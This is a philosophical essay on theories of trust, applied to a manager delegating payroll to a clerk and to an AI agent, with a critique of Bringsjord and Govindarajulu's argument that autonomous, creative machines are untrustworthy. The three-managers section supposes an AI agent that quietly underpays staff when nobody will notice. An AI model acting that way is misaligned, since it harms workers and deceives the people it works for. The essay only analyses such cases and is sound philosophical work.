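*The Many Facets of Trust*, by Baratella, Amaral and colleagues, avoids the problem by defining trust as an attitude in which the trustor counts on the trustee to act in a way that benefits her goals. On this definition, the trustee needn't want those goals or even know about them.

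### Goodwill, self-interest and the fact of being relied on

Several philosophers make motives central to trust because they want to explain why trust can end in betrayal. Baier argued that people who trust someone rely on that person's goodwill towards them or towards what they have put in that person's care, rather than on ill will, selfishness or habits that come from indifference. That would explain why a broken alarm clock can't betray anyone.

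Goodwill is directed at a person, so it is different from wanting the goal. The reluctant friend has plenty of goodwill but still hopes the woman misses her train. A kind clerk might round up the wages of colleagues who are behind with their rent. His goodwill towards the staff is real, but he doesn't want everyone to receive the correct pay, so the manager would be unwise to put him in charge of the payroll. Karen Jones argued more generally in 1996 that we can expect someone to be reliably benevolent and still not trust her, because her benevolence may not reflect the values that matter to us.

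The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further objections to Baier. People trust strangers without thinking the strangers are fond of them. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill but doesn't trust her. People sometimes resent being trusted, although few would mind being thought kind. Zac Cogley answered the trickster case by requiring the trustor to believe that the trustee *owes* her goodwill, since the trickster doesn't believe his victim owes him any. Jones answered the case of unwelcome trust by adding that the trustor expects the trustee to be favourably moved by the thought that she is relying on him.

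Jones later dropped goodwill from her account of trust. If goodwill means friendly feeling, people can trust without expecting it. If it also covers traits such as conscientiousness, she thought, it becomes a "meaningless catchall" for any positive motive. The goal condition faces a similar dilemma. If "wants the goal" means wanting it for its own sake, the bored clerk doesn't meet the condition, yet people trust him. If it means having any state that leads one to pursue the goal, everyone who pursues the goal meets the condition, whatever their reasons. This broad reading still excludes trustees who carry out an action without pursuing the goal, but it has little to do with benevolence.

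Russell Hardin held that a trustworthy person wants to maintain the relationship with the trustor, and so treats her interests as part of his own. He called this encapsulated interest. The account fits the clerk well, since he wants to keep his job and so has a reason to want the correct payroll that the manager wants. It works best where people know little about each other except what each stands to gain. It fits the taxi passenger less well, because the passenger will probably never meet the driver again. The driver may still have a similar reason to care about the passenger's interests if he needs to protect his reputation or licence.

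The standard counterexample is an employer who treats the women who work for him reasonably well, but only because he wants them around to fantasise about. He has an interest in the relationship and serves most of their interests, yet the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. The example is persuasive partly because it leaves out what they are trusting him to do. They might reasonably trust him to pay them on time but not to respect them. Hardin can't explain why discovering his motive might also damage their trust that he will pay them, even if the wages kept arriving. Perhaps they would start to wonder what else he wants, in which case his motive would matter because it changes what they expect him to do. Hardin treats one common reason for adopting a goal as the only one, whereas Castelfranchi's list includes others.

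On Jones's later account, the clerk is trustworthy if he finds the manager's reliance on him a compelling reason to run the payroll. When she tells him that she has booked a holiday for the last week of the month and is counting on him, she gives him a reason he didn't have before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the account allows for different ultimate motives, such as love, duty or conscientiousness. It does rule out indifference and ill will, since someone who felt nothing for the manager's situation, or enjoyed making it worse, wouldn't treat her reliance as a reason to help.

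This account captures something that predictions leave out, and it explains how trust can help bring about what the trustor hopes for. Castelfranchi and Falcone noticed in 2000 that trusting someone may give him a motive not to disappoint the trustor. Falcone and Miceli, in *The complex relationship between trusting and being trustworthy*, distinguish three mental paths to this motive. The main difficulty is that a trustee can't respond to reliance he doesn't know about, and Baier thought that people constantly trust one another without the trustee noticing. The objection matters little for delegated work, because the manager has to tell the clerk that he now handles the payroll. It matters more when passengers trust a bus driver or pedestrians trust drivers at a crossing.

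### Commitment without a motive

Katherine Hawley thought this attention to motives was a mistake. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to rely on him to do it while believing that he has a commitment to do it and that he will. The trustor needn't believe that he will do it *because* of the commitment. Commitments, in Hawley's sense, are things a person owes to others, whether or not he intends to do them. They may come from a promise, a role or a situation he never chose. The clerk acquired one by signing his contract, and he still has it even while he is secretly planning to walk out.

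In her best example, her partner comes to rely on her to cook dinner every evening and treats her as a responsible person, but knows that she doesn't want her cooking to become a matter of trust between them. If she goes out one night he will be hungry, but he has no grounds for feeling betrayed, because she never committed to cooking. Goodwill can't explain why he has no such grounds, since she may be as fond of him as ever, but the absence of a commitment can. Commitment also explains why the taxi passenger feels cheated. By accepting the fare, the driver took on an obligation to drive the passenger to the station by a reasonable route, whether or not he cared about the passenger catching the train.

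Critics object that an implicit or unwelcome commitment is weak evidence of what the trustee will do. But Hawley doesn't rely on the commitment as evidence, because she requires a separate belief that he will do it. Andrew Kirton's counterexample is harder to answer. A navy veteran recalled being in the water with other enlisted men after their ship sank, while the officers were relatively safe on lifeboats. The rescuers had a duty to save the officers first. The veteran had trusted them to ignore it, and he felt betrayed when they followed it and nearly let him drown. Hawley could reply that the rescuers also had a wider commitment to help whoever was in most danger. That is plausible here, but if she can always find a wider commitment when she needs one, there is a risk that "commitment", like "goodwill", can be made to fit almost any case.

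A payroll clerk might plan to embezzle but wait for a better opportunity. If he runs this month's payroll honestly, he has kept his commitment, and Hawley says that this is enough to be trustworthy in that respect, "regardless of motive". A manager who discovered his plan would still take the payroll away from him at once. Hawley can explain this, because the clerk is also committed to not stealing next month, and the manager now believes that he will break that commitment. On Hawley's account, the manager cares about the clerk's motives as evidence of which commitments he will keep, and for how long.

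Castelfranchi and Falcone could accept much of this, since they already require a belief that the trustee's intention is stable. The remaining disagreement is whether a motive can matter to trust apart from what it predicts. It sometimes can, as when someone learns that a friend visited her in hospital only to impress a mutual acquaintance. She received every visit she was counting on and may never need another, but she may still feel betrayed because she had trusted him to care about her. The stronger form of social trust describes this case correctly, although the belief she needed was that he cared about her, which the goal condition doesn't include.

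### How much the trustor leaves open

Thomas Simpson, among others, has concluded that trust comes in several forms. That view fits these cases better than a single account does, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers still hope for one. A trustor can hold only the disposition belief about a spreadsheet. If the trustee has a mind and the trustor has told it exactly what to do, the willingness belief, together with a belief that the intention will last, seems to be enough. The passenger who names a station and the manager who hands over a fixed routine both trust in this sense.

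The goal condition is more plausible when the trustor specifies the result and leaves the means to the trustee. *Trust Theory* distinguishes this "open" delegation from the closed kind, and Castelfranchi and Falcone warn against giving a trustee choices and plans that are beyond him. Their concern is his ability, but open delegation also depends on his goal. Suppose the 25th is a Saturday, when the bank makes no payments. A clerk who intends only to run the payroll on the 25th will do what he intended, but the staff will not get their wages until Monday. If the manager asked him to make sure that everyone received the correct pay on time, she was counting on him to notice the problem and send the file on Friday. He will do that only if he treats timely pay as his own goal.

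His reason for having that aim can be any of those on Castelfranchi's list, as long as it still motivates him to get the result when the usual action no longer produces it. A clerk who fears complaints from the staff has such a reason, but one who is rewarded for every file he sends would still send the file on Saturday. The manager could avoid the issue by writing instructions for weekends, bank holidays and everything else she can think of, but then she would be doing part of the job she wanted to hand over.

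Her delegation to the AI agent is open, since it doesn't ask her at each step. To trust it in this way, she has to believe both that it will send the file and that it is aiming to get her staff paid correctly and on time. She also has to believe that it would keep aiming at this when the routine breaks down, though she doesn't have to believe that it likes her staff.

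## What follows when the belief is missing?

Suppose the manager lacks the belief that her AI agent is aiming to get the staff paid correctly. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu conclude that she doesn't trust the agent, which follows logically from their premise. They also conclude that she finds the agent untrustworthy, but this follows only from how they have chosen to use that word.

### The contrapositive

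Everyone who borrows books from the town library has a library card, so somebody without a card hasn't borrowed any books there. It is always valid to infer "if not Q, then not P" from "if P, then Q", and logicians call the second statement the contrapositive of the first. If somebody without a card had borrowed a book, the claim about borrowers would be false. Two similar inferences aren't valid. Having a card doesn't show that someone has borrowed a book, and never having borrowed a book doesn't show that someone has no card.

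Bringsjord and Govindarajulu reason about trust in the same way. Let p be the claim that the trustee wants the trustor's goal and wants to perform the action in order to serve it. Then:

- Premise: Trustᵢ(j, α, φ) → Belᵢ p
- Contrapositive: ¬Belᵢ p → ¬Trustᵢ(j, α, φ)

The premise implies that a trustor who doesn't believe p doesn't trust. This applies to many people, because p has two halves and a trustor who doubts either half doesn't believe p. A manager may be sure that her clerk wants the staff to get their wages, but suspect that he would rather an outside firm did the work. On this premise, she doesn't trust him with the payroll.

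Bringsjord and Govindarajulu then say how they will use a word. A trustor who doesn't trust a trustee with an action and a goal, they say, finds that trustee untrustworthy with respect to the pair:

- Stipulation: ¬Trustᵢ(j, α, φ) → Untrustworthyᵢ(j, α, φ)

They regard this as a natural way to talk and don't argue for it. People can define their terms as they like, but "finds" and "untrustworthy" already have meanings that readers will have in mind. Someone who has never eaten an oyster doesn't enjoy oysters, but that doesn't mean she finds them disgusting.

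The thin notion of trustworthiness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't support the stipulation. It makes a trustee untrustworthy for anyone who *can't* trust it, whereas the stipulation applies to anyone who *doesn't* trust it. For example, a manager who met her new clerk ten minutes ago may not trust him with the payroll yet, although she could well do so after a week.

### Three managers

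Brenda, Joyce and Pat manage the payroll at three different firms, which all use the same AI agent.

Brenda has gone through six months of its logs. It queried nearly every overtime claim and never queried a deduction. She concludes that it is trying to keep the wage bill down and will underpay people when nobody is likely to notice.

Joyce has read arguments for and against the idea that such a program wants anything. She thinks both sides have a point and has no opinion about what her agent wants.

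Pat inherited a working payroll system two years ago. The staff get paid every month, and she has never wondered what the AI agent running it aims to do.

None of them believes p, but only Brenda believes that p is false:

- Brenda: Bel ¬p
- Joyce and Pat: ¬Bel p ∧ ¬Bel ¬p

Believing that p is false is different from not believing p. Herzig and colleagues use a standard logic of belief called KD45, in which nobody believes both a statement and its negation. So if Brenda believes that p is false, she doesn't believe p. But in this logic, she can also lack the belief that p without believing that p is false.

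Joyce and Pat look alike in this notation, although their states of mind are quite different. KD45 also includes negative introspection, the rule that anyone who lacks a belief believes that she lacks it. This describes Joyce well enough but not Pat, who has thought about neither the agent's aims nor her own lack of an opinion about them.

On Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's reading, all three managers find the agent untrustworthy, but only Brenda distrusts it. She wants it to stop handling the payroll and may want to check whether anyone is owed back pay. Joyce might ask a clerk to work out the wages separately for a few months and compare the results. Pat would be surprised to hear that she had made any judgment about the agent.

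Even Brenda's distrust requires more than believing that p is false. Suppose she thought the agent cared only about getting good ratings from her and would therefore pay everyone correctly. She would believe that it didn't want her goal for its own sake and so, on a strict reading of p, that p is false. But she would have no more reason to distrust it than to distrust the clerk who works only for his wage.

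Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula for the degree of trust separates the managers better. With the earlier values of 0.95 for opportunity, 0.9 for ability and 0.9 for persistence, Brenda's degree of trust is about 0.08 if she gives the agent's intention to pay people correctly a value of 0.1. If Joyce has to name a number and says 0.5, hers is about 0.38. Pat has no number to put in, and assigning her 0.5 as well would credit her with an estimate she has never made. A section title in *Trust Theory* describes the difference between lack of trust and diffidence as "Not Simply a Matter of Degree", and Pat's case is a good reason to agree.

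### A hammer, a suitcase and a brother

Nobody believes that a hammer wants the nail to go in. If trust requires that belief, nobody trusts a hammer, and by the stipulation everyone finds every hammer untrustworthy. But a carpenter would ordinarily call a hammer untrustworthy if its head was loose, to distinguish it from a sound one.

Castelfranchi and Falcone's own theory avoids this result because it allows people to trust tools. *Trust Logics and Their Horn Fragments* (Nygren, 2015) mentions that people do talk as if an alarm clock believed it was seven in the evening. A defender of the goal condition could similarly say that the hammer "wants" to drive nails, but then the AI agent also "wants" to run the payroll, and the belief is no longer missing.

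On this account, the manager also finds strangers, and therefore nearly everyone on earth, untrustworthy with respect to her payroll. For example, she finds a particular dentist in Lisbon untrustworthy in this respect because she has never heard of him and so has no opinion on whether he would want her staff to get the correct pay.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu could object that they mean only cases where one party has asked for help and the other has agreed to give it. That limit would exclude the hammer and the dentist, although the stipulation doesn't contain it. It would still include a woman on a station platform who agrees to watch a traveller's suitcase while he buys a coffee. If he goes off without forming any view about what she wants, then by this definition he finds her untrustworthy even as he leaves his suitcase with her.

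The stipulation gives an even stranger result when the trustor lacks the goal that the socio-cognitive model requires for trust. The manager's brother may think her clerk is the most honest and capable in the city, but have no stake in her payroll and never expect to have one. He doesn't trust the clerk to run it, because he isn't counting on anyone to run it. The stipulation then classifies the clerk as untrustworthy, despite the brother's high opinion of him.

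### A fact about the trustor

The same program runs all three payrolls. Pat might come to distrust it if she read Brenda's logs, and Joyce might come to believe p if she heard a persuasive talk from the vendor. The stipulated verdict would then change for Joyce, even though the program had stayed the same.

Trustworthiness can be relative to a trustor without depending on her opinions in this way. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs and harmless to most people, but a dog's lack of beliefs about chocolate isn't what makes it poisonous. Similarly, a clerk may be trustworthy for a manager he respects but not for one he despises. This depends on how he would treat each of them, and both managers could be wrong about that.

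The embezzler with the clean record would pass the test because his manager believes he wants everyone to get the correct pay. An honest clerk she has never thought about would fail it. In both cases, the stipulated verdict matches the manager's beliefs but is wrong about whether the clerk is honest.

The choice of word also matters to the person it describes. A clerk who learned that his manager distrusted him for no good reason would probably feel hurt or angry. If she told him only that she hadn't considered him for the job, he might be disappointed, but she wouldn't have accused him of anything.

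Being untrustworthy isn't always a fault, even in the ordinary sense. Karen Jones points out that two people may count on someone to do incompatible things. Suppose the manager is relying on the clerk to send the payment file at nine, and the clerk's sister is relying on him to drive her to hospital at nine. He has to let one of them down, and Jones concludes that people can sometimes be required to be untrustworthy. She uses this to argue against the view that trustworthiness is a virtue, since nobody can be required to have a vice. Nancy Potter, who defends that view, distinguishes being trustworthy towards a particular person from the general character trait of "full trustworthiness", so the clerk could fail the manager this morning and still have the trait.

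### Distrust, mistrust and lack of trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish different ways of failing to trust. Castelfranchi, Emiliano Lorini and colleagues formalised distrust, mistrust and lack of trust as separate concepts in the paper that introduced comparative trust. Nygren explains how the theory distinguishes them and insists that none is simply the negation of trust. Each excludes trust, but failing to trust doesn't imply any particular one of them.

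| State | What the trustor thinks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | The trustee is unable or unwilling to perform the action | Brenda, who expects the agent to underpay people |
| Mistrust | The trustee is able and willing to bring about the opposite of her goal | A manager who thinks the agent is skilfully sending wages to the wrong accounts |
| Lack of trust, in the theory's narrow sense | Nothing, good or bad | Pat, if she has never formed an opinion of the agent |
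| Not trusting | Anything short of trust | All of them, and Joyce |

Joyce is hard to place. She knows from testing that the agent gets the sums right, so she has a good opinion of its ability but no opinion of its aims. If lack of trust in the narrow sense means having no opinion of the trustee at all, her case doesn't fit that description either.

The contrapositive establishes only the last row, lack of trust in the broad, everyday sense. This can result from a negative opinion, a mixed one or none at all. To infer distrust, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu would need a further premise about what the trustor does believe.

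Most philosophers also think it is possible to neither trust nor distrust someone. On this view, trust and distrust are contraries, like "the wall is black" and "the wall is white", which can't both be true but can both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Paul Faulkner as a dissenter. If a lack of trust always meant distrust, the stipulation would be much closer to ordinary usage, but Pat would then have to distrust a program whose aims she has never thought about.

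Distrust also takes more than a refusal to rely on someone. A manager who keeps the payroll away from a clerk because the clerk already works late every night doesn't necessarily distrust him. On Hawley's definition, you distrust someone if you believe he has a commitment to do something but don't rely on him to do it. Brenda therefore distrusts the agent only if she thinks it has a commitment to pay people correctly. If she thinks a program can't owe anybody anything, she might have to direct her distrust at the vendor. The definition may be too broad in other cases. Jason D'Cruz describes a financier who buys insurance that will earn him a profit if borrowers default. The financier believes they are committed to repaying and doesn't rely on them to do it, but it would be odd to say he distrusts them.

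Lack of trust can be the right response to the evidence. Alfano and Huijts's *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance* discusses how warranted lack of trust and outright distrust can each benefit people, including by protecting them from harm. Joyce's months of checking may be what a careful manager should do with a new system. If the checks find nothing wrong, she was still right to make them, even though the agent was never untrustworthy.

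### Trusting without the belief

Several philosophers deny that trust requires even the belief that the trustee will act. Their view challenges the premise, assumed so far, that trust requires a belief about the trustee's motives.

Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, which is reliance plus a prediction, from affective trust, in which the trustor expects something *of* the trustee. Carbonell (2021), in *Actions of Trust and their Cognitive Motivation*, illustrates the difference with Immanuel Kant, whose daily walk through Königsberg was famously regular. In Carbonell's story, the nurses at a hospital give their patients medicine when they see Kant go by. One day he stays at home and the patients suffer. The nurses may be disappointed, but he hasn't betrayed them. A nurse then explains the problem and begs him to pass the hospital at the usual time every day, and he promises to. From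 then on the nurses think that he *should* come by, and they could justly feel betrayed if he didn't.

According to Faulkner, a nurse could trust Kant in this second way without believing that he will come. She might think his health is too uncertain for her to predict whether he will, but still wait at the window because he gave his word. Carbonell accepts this but argues that she still needs the weaker belief that trusting him might get the medicine to her patients on time. If she knew that he had broken his leg that morning, there would be no point in waiting.

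If the premise required only Carbonell's weaker belief, we could conclude much less about the payroll agent from the contrapositive. All three managers can believe that leaving the payroll to the agent might get the staff paid correctly, since even Brenda thinks it sometimes does. A manager could also hold this belief while thinking that the agent has no motives, because it is a belief about the result.

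Evidence also poses a problem for the belief view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Judith Baker's case of someone who goes on trusting a friend despite evidence of his guilt. Beliefs are supposed to give way to such evidence. Faulkner adds that a person who will believe in someone only once she has proof doesn't really trust him.

Philosophers who think trust is a belief also have a good example. Suppose a woman lends £100 to a relative who has never repaid a loan. She can feel cheerful about it and hope that this time will be different, but she probably stopped trusting him years ago. The obvious explanation is that she doesn't believe he will pay her back. Her attitude is harder to distinguish from trust if trust is optimism.

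Defenders of belief-based models also have an answer to therapeutic trust, as in McGeer's example of parents who lend their teenager the car for his own good. Pamela Hieronymi argues that this isn't trust in the full sense, because the usefulness of trusting somebody is no evidence that he is trustworthy. She points out that the teenager could reasonably complain that his parents didn't really trust him. McGeer takes nearly the opposite view, that trust is more substantial when it goes beyond the evidence, and she thinks the parents' hope can help the teenager see himself as someone who deserves it. Both descriptions seem right for some families. But McGeer's defence works only if the trustee can recognise the trustor's hope and want to live up to it.

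The same is true of Faulkner's affective trust. The trustor expects the trustee to treat her dependence on him as a reason to act, though she doesn't have to predict what he will do. Holton's account also involves treating the trustee as a person responsible for his actions. A manager who replaces the belief view with either account no longer needs to predict that the agent will do its job, but she still has to regard it as something that can respond to reasons or bear responsibility, which is no easier than believing that it has motives.

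Nguyen's account avoids the question of motives by treating trust as a settled disposition not to question whether something will perform. On this account, Pat may trust the agent more fully than anyone else in the story, since she has depended on it every month for two years without thinking to doubt it. She hasn't considered its aims, so she counts as finding it untrustworthy on the stipulated reading, but on Nguyen's account this helps explain why she trusts it. Joyce may have stopped trusting the agent when she started reading about it.

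### Beliefs that nobody has spelled out

Castelfranchi and Falcone anticipated part of this challenge. *Trust Theory* has a section on weakening the "Belief-Base" of trust, which covers implicit beliefs, acceptances and trust by default. A belief theorist could use any of these to argue that Pat has the required attitude after all.

An implicit belief is one that a person holds but has not put into words. Someone who sits on a chair has usually not thought "this will hold me", but she would say so at once if asked. Herzig and colleagues' definition of dispositional trust similarly covers a customer who wants nothing from a shop today but believes the seller would send her whatever she paid for.

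It is less clear that Pat has an implicit belief about the agent. If a colleague asked whether her clerk wanted the staff to get their wages, she would probably say "of course", which suggests she believed it all along. If the colleague asked the same about the agent, she might say "I suppose so" or "it's a computer program". Either answer could be an opinion she formed on the spot, which would show that she was ready to form a belief when asked, but not that she already had one.

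To accept a claim is to use it as a premise in planning, whether or not one believes it. A barrister may build a defence on her client's story without deciding whether he is telling the truth. Joyce could likewise plan her month on the assumption that the agent is aiming at correct pay. This would let her trust the agent despite her doubts, but it makes trust look very much like reliance, which also means acting on an assumption. If accepting a claim about the trustee's motives is enough for trust, the belief theorist has to explain how trusting differs from making the best of an uncertain situation.

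Trust by default is a presumption that stands until something counts against it. Tony Coady thinks people should start by trusting what others tell them. Jones and others think the right starting point depends on the subject and the society, so a presumption that is sensible in an honest town may be foolish in a corrupt one. A manager might reasonably presume that a clerk with good references means to do the job properly. It is harder to say whether she may presume anything similar about an AI agent, because the custom of trusting new clerks developed with human clerks.

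These replies make the premise more plausible, but they also make it harder to show that anyone lacks the required belief. If the premise demands an explicit belief about motives, it is false of much everyday trust. If an implicit belief or a default presumption is enough, the premise may well be true, but then Pat's never having considered the matter doesn't show that she lacks the belief. Usually, a person lacks it only if something has removed the presumption. Brenda lost it because of evidence that the agent was underpaying people, and Joyce lost it because she doubted whether programs want anything, though that doubt gave her no reason to think badly of this one.

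The belief-based view still implies that if Joyce doesn't believe, even tacitly or by default, that the agent is aiming at correct pay, she doesn't trust it in the open-ended way she would trust a good clerk. She may rely on it anyway and book a holiday for the last week of the month. But whether the agent is a bad trustee depends on what it would do with her payroll while she was away, and her missing belief is no evidence about that.

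## Are autonomous and creative machines untrustworthy by nature?

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu have another argument, which doesn't depend on how much the manager knows. They imagine an observer who knows what everyone believes and wants, and who reasons without error. They argue that even this observer would find a machine that is both autonomous and creative untrustworthy. If they are right, and Joyce's payroll agent is such a machine, she has little reason to continue her months of checking.

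In a chapter of *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Scholz and Reid, 2018), Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argue informally that an artificial agent that is autonomous and creative will *tend* to be untrustworthy from the viewpoint of a rational, fully informed agent. They also give a formal version, a theorem they call naive. The theorem omits "tend", so it applies to every autonomous and creative trustee that agrees to help someone.

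### The observer, the surprise and the oracle

Philosophers have long used an ideal observer in ethics. On that approach, which Bringsjord and Govindarajulu trace to Adam Smith, an action is right if a perfectly informed and perfectly rational onlooker would regard it as right. They borrow the onlooker for questions about knowledge and decision. Their observer knows what every other agent believes, knows, wants and intends at each moment, and also which of these states an agent lacks. Suppose the payroll agent j knows that the manager i knows that two plus two is four. Then the observer o knows this too:

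K(o, t, K(j, t, K(i, t, 2 + 2 = 4)))

Here K stands for "knows" and t for the time. The observer also knows everything it can derive from what it knows. But it can't solve every case of a problem that computers can't solve in general.

The observer watches a *collaborative situation*, in which one agent has a goal, tells another agent about it and asks it to contribute an action, and the second agent agrees. The manager is in such a situation as soon as her AI agent agrees to run the payroll.

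Researchers have built machines that write stories, compose music and prove theorems. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu think the successful ones all do things their audience didn't expect, given what the audience knew, believed and wanted. They call this theory-of-mind creativity, since what counts as a surprise depends on what is in other people's minds. By this standard, the payroll agent would be creative just by sending the payment file on the Friday before a weekend payday when the manager didn't expect it to.

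Autonomy is harder to define. The intuitive idea is that an autonomous agent could have done something else, but Bringsjord and Govindarajulu don't try to formalise this. They use what they call a "trick" from the theory of computation, and make four assumptions about an autonomous action:

- The agent performs the action if and only if it will bring the agent more utility in the long run than any alternative. (Utility is a measure of how good the results are for the agent.)
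- Which action brings the most utility follows from some formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and everything that they imply.
- Working out whether it follows is a problem like the *Entscheidungsproblem*, the search for a mechanical procedure that would determine whether any given statement follows from given axioms. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such procedure.
- Only an oracle can answer the question. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that simply supplies correct answers to problems that a computer can't solve.

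A footnote mentions a different approach, which measures a machine's autonomy by the Kolmogorov complexity of its program. This is the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reproduce the program. Both approaches judge autonomy by how hard it is to work out or summarise what the machine does, without referring to what it is trying to achieve.

### The proof

The proof also needs a principle about when the observer withholds its trust. Let p again be the claim that the trustee wants the trustor's goal and wants to perform the action in order to serve it. According to the principle, a rational observer finds the trustee untrustworthy with that action and goal if all of these hold:

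- The observer knows that p is as likely as not.
- The observer knows that if the trustor doesn't believe p, the trustor doesn't trust the trustee.
- The observer has no other rational basis for trusting the trustee with that action and goal.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu regard this as extremely plausible, and probably true simply because of what the words mean, like "all large horses are horses". Applied to the payroll, the proof then goes as follows:

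1. The manager wants the staff to receive the correct pay, and the agent has agreed to run the payroll.
2. The agent therefore knows what she wants, and knows that she believes its contribution will succeed.
3. The agent is creative, so it may want to surprise her about its contribution.
4. The agent is autonomous, so only the oracle could settle whether it will surprise her.
5. The observer has no oracle, so it can't find out.
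6. By the principle, the observer finds the agent untrustworthy with the payroll.

The proof doesn't require the agent to be greedy or malicious, or to have surprised anyone before. It doesn't require the manager to doubt the agent either. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu introduce their principle as one that passes a failure of trust from the trustor to the observer, but at the start of the proof the manager expects the agent to succeed, and she may trust it completely. The principle requires only that she *wouldn't* trust the agent if she didn't believe p, so there may be no failure of trust to pass on, and all the doubt has to come from the observer.

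### Three simulations with blocks

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu illustrate the theorem with ShadowProver, a program Govindarajulu wrote to find proofs in a logic with operators for belief, knowledge, intention and obligation. Earlier programs translated such operators into ordinary logic, which tends to produce contradictions unless the translation is so elaborate that it makes the program unusably slow. ShadowProver applies the rules for the operators first, then replaces each formula with a simpler "shadow" in ordinary logic and looks for a proof among the shadows. It repeats these steps until it finds a proof or runs out of possibilities.

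The simulations take place in Blocks World, a toy environment that AI researchers have used for decades. Block 2 sits on block 1. One agent, the requester, wants block 3 on block 1 and knows that someone has to remove block 2 first. It asks another agent, the helper, to remove it.

In the opening simulation, the helper isn't autonomous. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu take this to mean that it performs an action for a goal whenever another agent controls it and has asked for the action, and the helper believes that this agent wants the goal and that the action is necessary. Since these conditions hold, the observer can prove that the helper will remove block 2, and so can trust it.

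They then changed one assumption, so that the observer no longer knows that the helper believes the action is necessary. The observer can't prove that the helper will remove the block, so it doesn't trust the helper.

The last simulation is meant to mirror the theorem. The observer can't prove, for any single action, both that the requester believes the helper will perform it and that the helper will perform it, so the observer again can't trust the helper. ShadowProver handled all three cases in about 30 seconds on a 2011 laptop.

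It didn't check the theorem itself, which Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say has only an informal proof that a machine couldn't verify. The simulations also provide little support for a link between autonomy and untrustworthiness. The observer stopped trusting the helper because the observer had lost a piece of information, not because the helper had become more autonomous or creative. An ideal observer would always have that information, since it knows what every agent believes.

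The trusted helper also fits the goal condition poorly. It removes the block because its controller asked it to, and nothing in the definition requires it to want block 3 on block 1. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's definition of trust began with the goal condition, but in the simulations they replaced it with the requirement that the observer be able to prove that the helper will act.

That requirement is far too strict for ordinary trust. The manager trusted her clerk to degree 0.62, though she couldn't have proved that he would do any particular thing. If she could have, she would hardly have needed to trust him. Failing to prove that the clerk will run the payroll is also different from proving that he won't.

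### A surprise that may never come

In the proof, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu write that a creative agent "may" desire to surprise the trustor. Their principle applies only if p is as likely as not, which is a much stronger claim. The clerk may be planning to emigrate to New Zealand, since nothing rules it out, but it would be unreasonable for the manager to put the chance at 50 per cent.

A 0.5 chance of success is below her earlier threshold of about 0.67, so she should do the payroll herself. But if the agent spoiled only one payroll in a thousand for the sake of a surprise, she could delegate without much worry.

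An observer who knows everybody's desires has plenty of evidence about whether the agent will want to surprise the manager, so they need not assume that the two possibilities are equally likely. A defender might call that assumption fair when nobody has any evidence, but even then the answer depends on how one counts the possibilities. The agent could pay everyone as expected, too much, too little, too early or not at all. If these five were equally likely, the chance of the expected payroll would be 20 per cent, not 50.

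Their wording also causes a small technical problem. They define two propositions as "counterbalanced" when the two are equally likely. Taken literally, this definition would be met if it were 99 per cent likely that the agent wanted the goal and 99 per cent likely that it wanted to perform the action to serve it, which would be an excellent reason to trust the agent. They presumably mean that both being true is as likely as not.

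It is also doubtful that creativity implies a desire to surprise. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu define a creative machine as one that surprises its audience, not as one that wants to. A comedian wants to surprise people, but a mathematician who finds an unexpected proof may only have wanted to solve the problem.

Many surprises are also what the trustor hoped for. In open delegation, the manager counts on the agent to think of things she hasn't. She may be unable to predict a good chess program's next move, but she can safely predict that it will try to win. Similarly, an agent that sends the file on Friday does something she didn't expect but serves her goal, so she has more reason to trust it afterwards.

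A machine's refusal can also be a good sign. In their introduction, Abbass and colleagues discuss another chapter, on machines that can reject a goal someone gives them. They consider this ability important for trust when, for instance, the machine knows the action would be illegal. If a new owner told the payroll agent to leave overtime off the payslips and it refused, the owner might be very surprised, but the staff would probably trust it more.

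### What the observer doesn't know

The observer knows what the agent wants, including whether the agent wants the staff to receive the correct pay and whether it wants to run the payroll for that purpose. The observer therefore knows whether p is true, so it can't consider p as likely as not, and the principle that is supposed to prove the theorem never applies.

The observer must therefore lack knowledge of the agent's future choice. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu more or less acknowledge this when they write that the outcome is locked inside the oracle. But then the conclusion is no longer about motives, only about whether anyone can predict what the agent will do.

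They could try to reintroduce motives by pointing out that desires change. The agent may want the staff to have their money on the 1st and want something else by the 25th. This is a doubt about what Castelfranchi and Falcone call persistence, and it is reasonable with a new kind of trustee. But it doesn't make a change of mind as likely as not. People's desires change too, and most clerks who mean to run the payroll at the start of the month still mean to at the end.

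The observer may also be able to predict the agent's choice. Church and Turing showed that no single procedure answers every question of a certain kind, but many questions of that kind are easy. For example, no general procedure can determine for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, but anyone can see that a program that only prints "hello" will stop. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu make the same point in a footnote, where they note that ShadowProver can solve particular problems from classes that are unsolvable in general. They would need to show that predicting whether the agent will run this month's payroll is one of the hard cases.

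The definitions make this difficult. Suppose the agent is going to run the payroll honestly. Because the action is autonomous, the formal theory must entail that it brings the agent the most utility. The observer knows everything it can derive from what it knows, so if it knows the theory, it knows that the agent will run the payroll honestly. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu could say that the observer doesn't know the theory. But then its doubt would come from missing information, as in the simulation with the forgetful observer, and would have little to do with the agent's autonomy.

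Taken literally, the definition also excludes every machine a firm could buy, because no real computer contains an oracle. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu describe their version as a decent stand-in for whatever a full account of autonomy would include. People can't work out in advance what a machine that meets the definition will do, and the same is often true of real machines. But with real machines, the reason is usually that the calculation is too long or that nobody has seen the inputs yet, and in those cases people can still make good estimates.

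### Another reason to trust

The principle applies only if the observer has "no other rational basis" for trusting the trustee, which leaves out many cases. A manager who has watched an agent run the payroll correctly for two years has some basis for trusting it with the next one. Someone who has examined how the agent was trained, or who can inspect its internal workings, may have another. These reasons may be strong or weak, but each is the kind that would stop the principle from applying.

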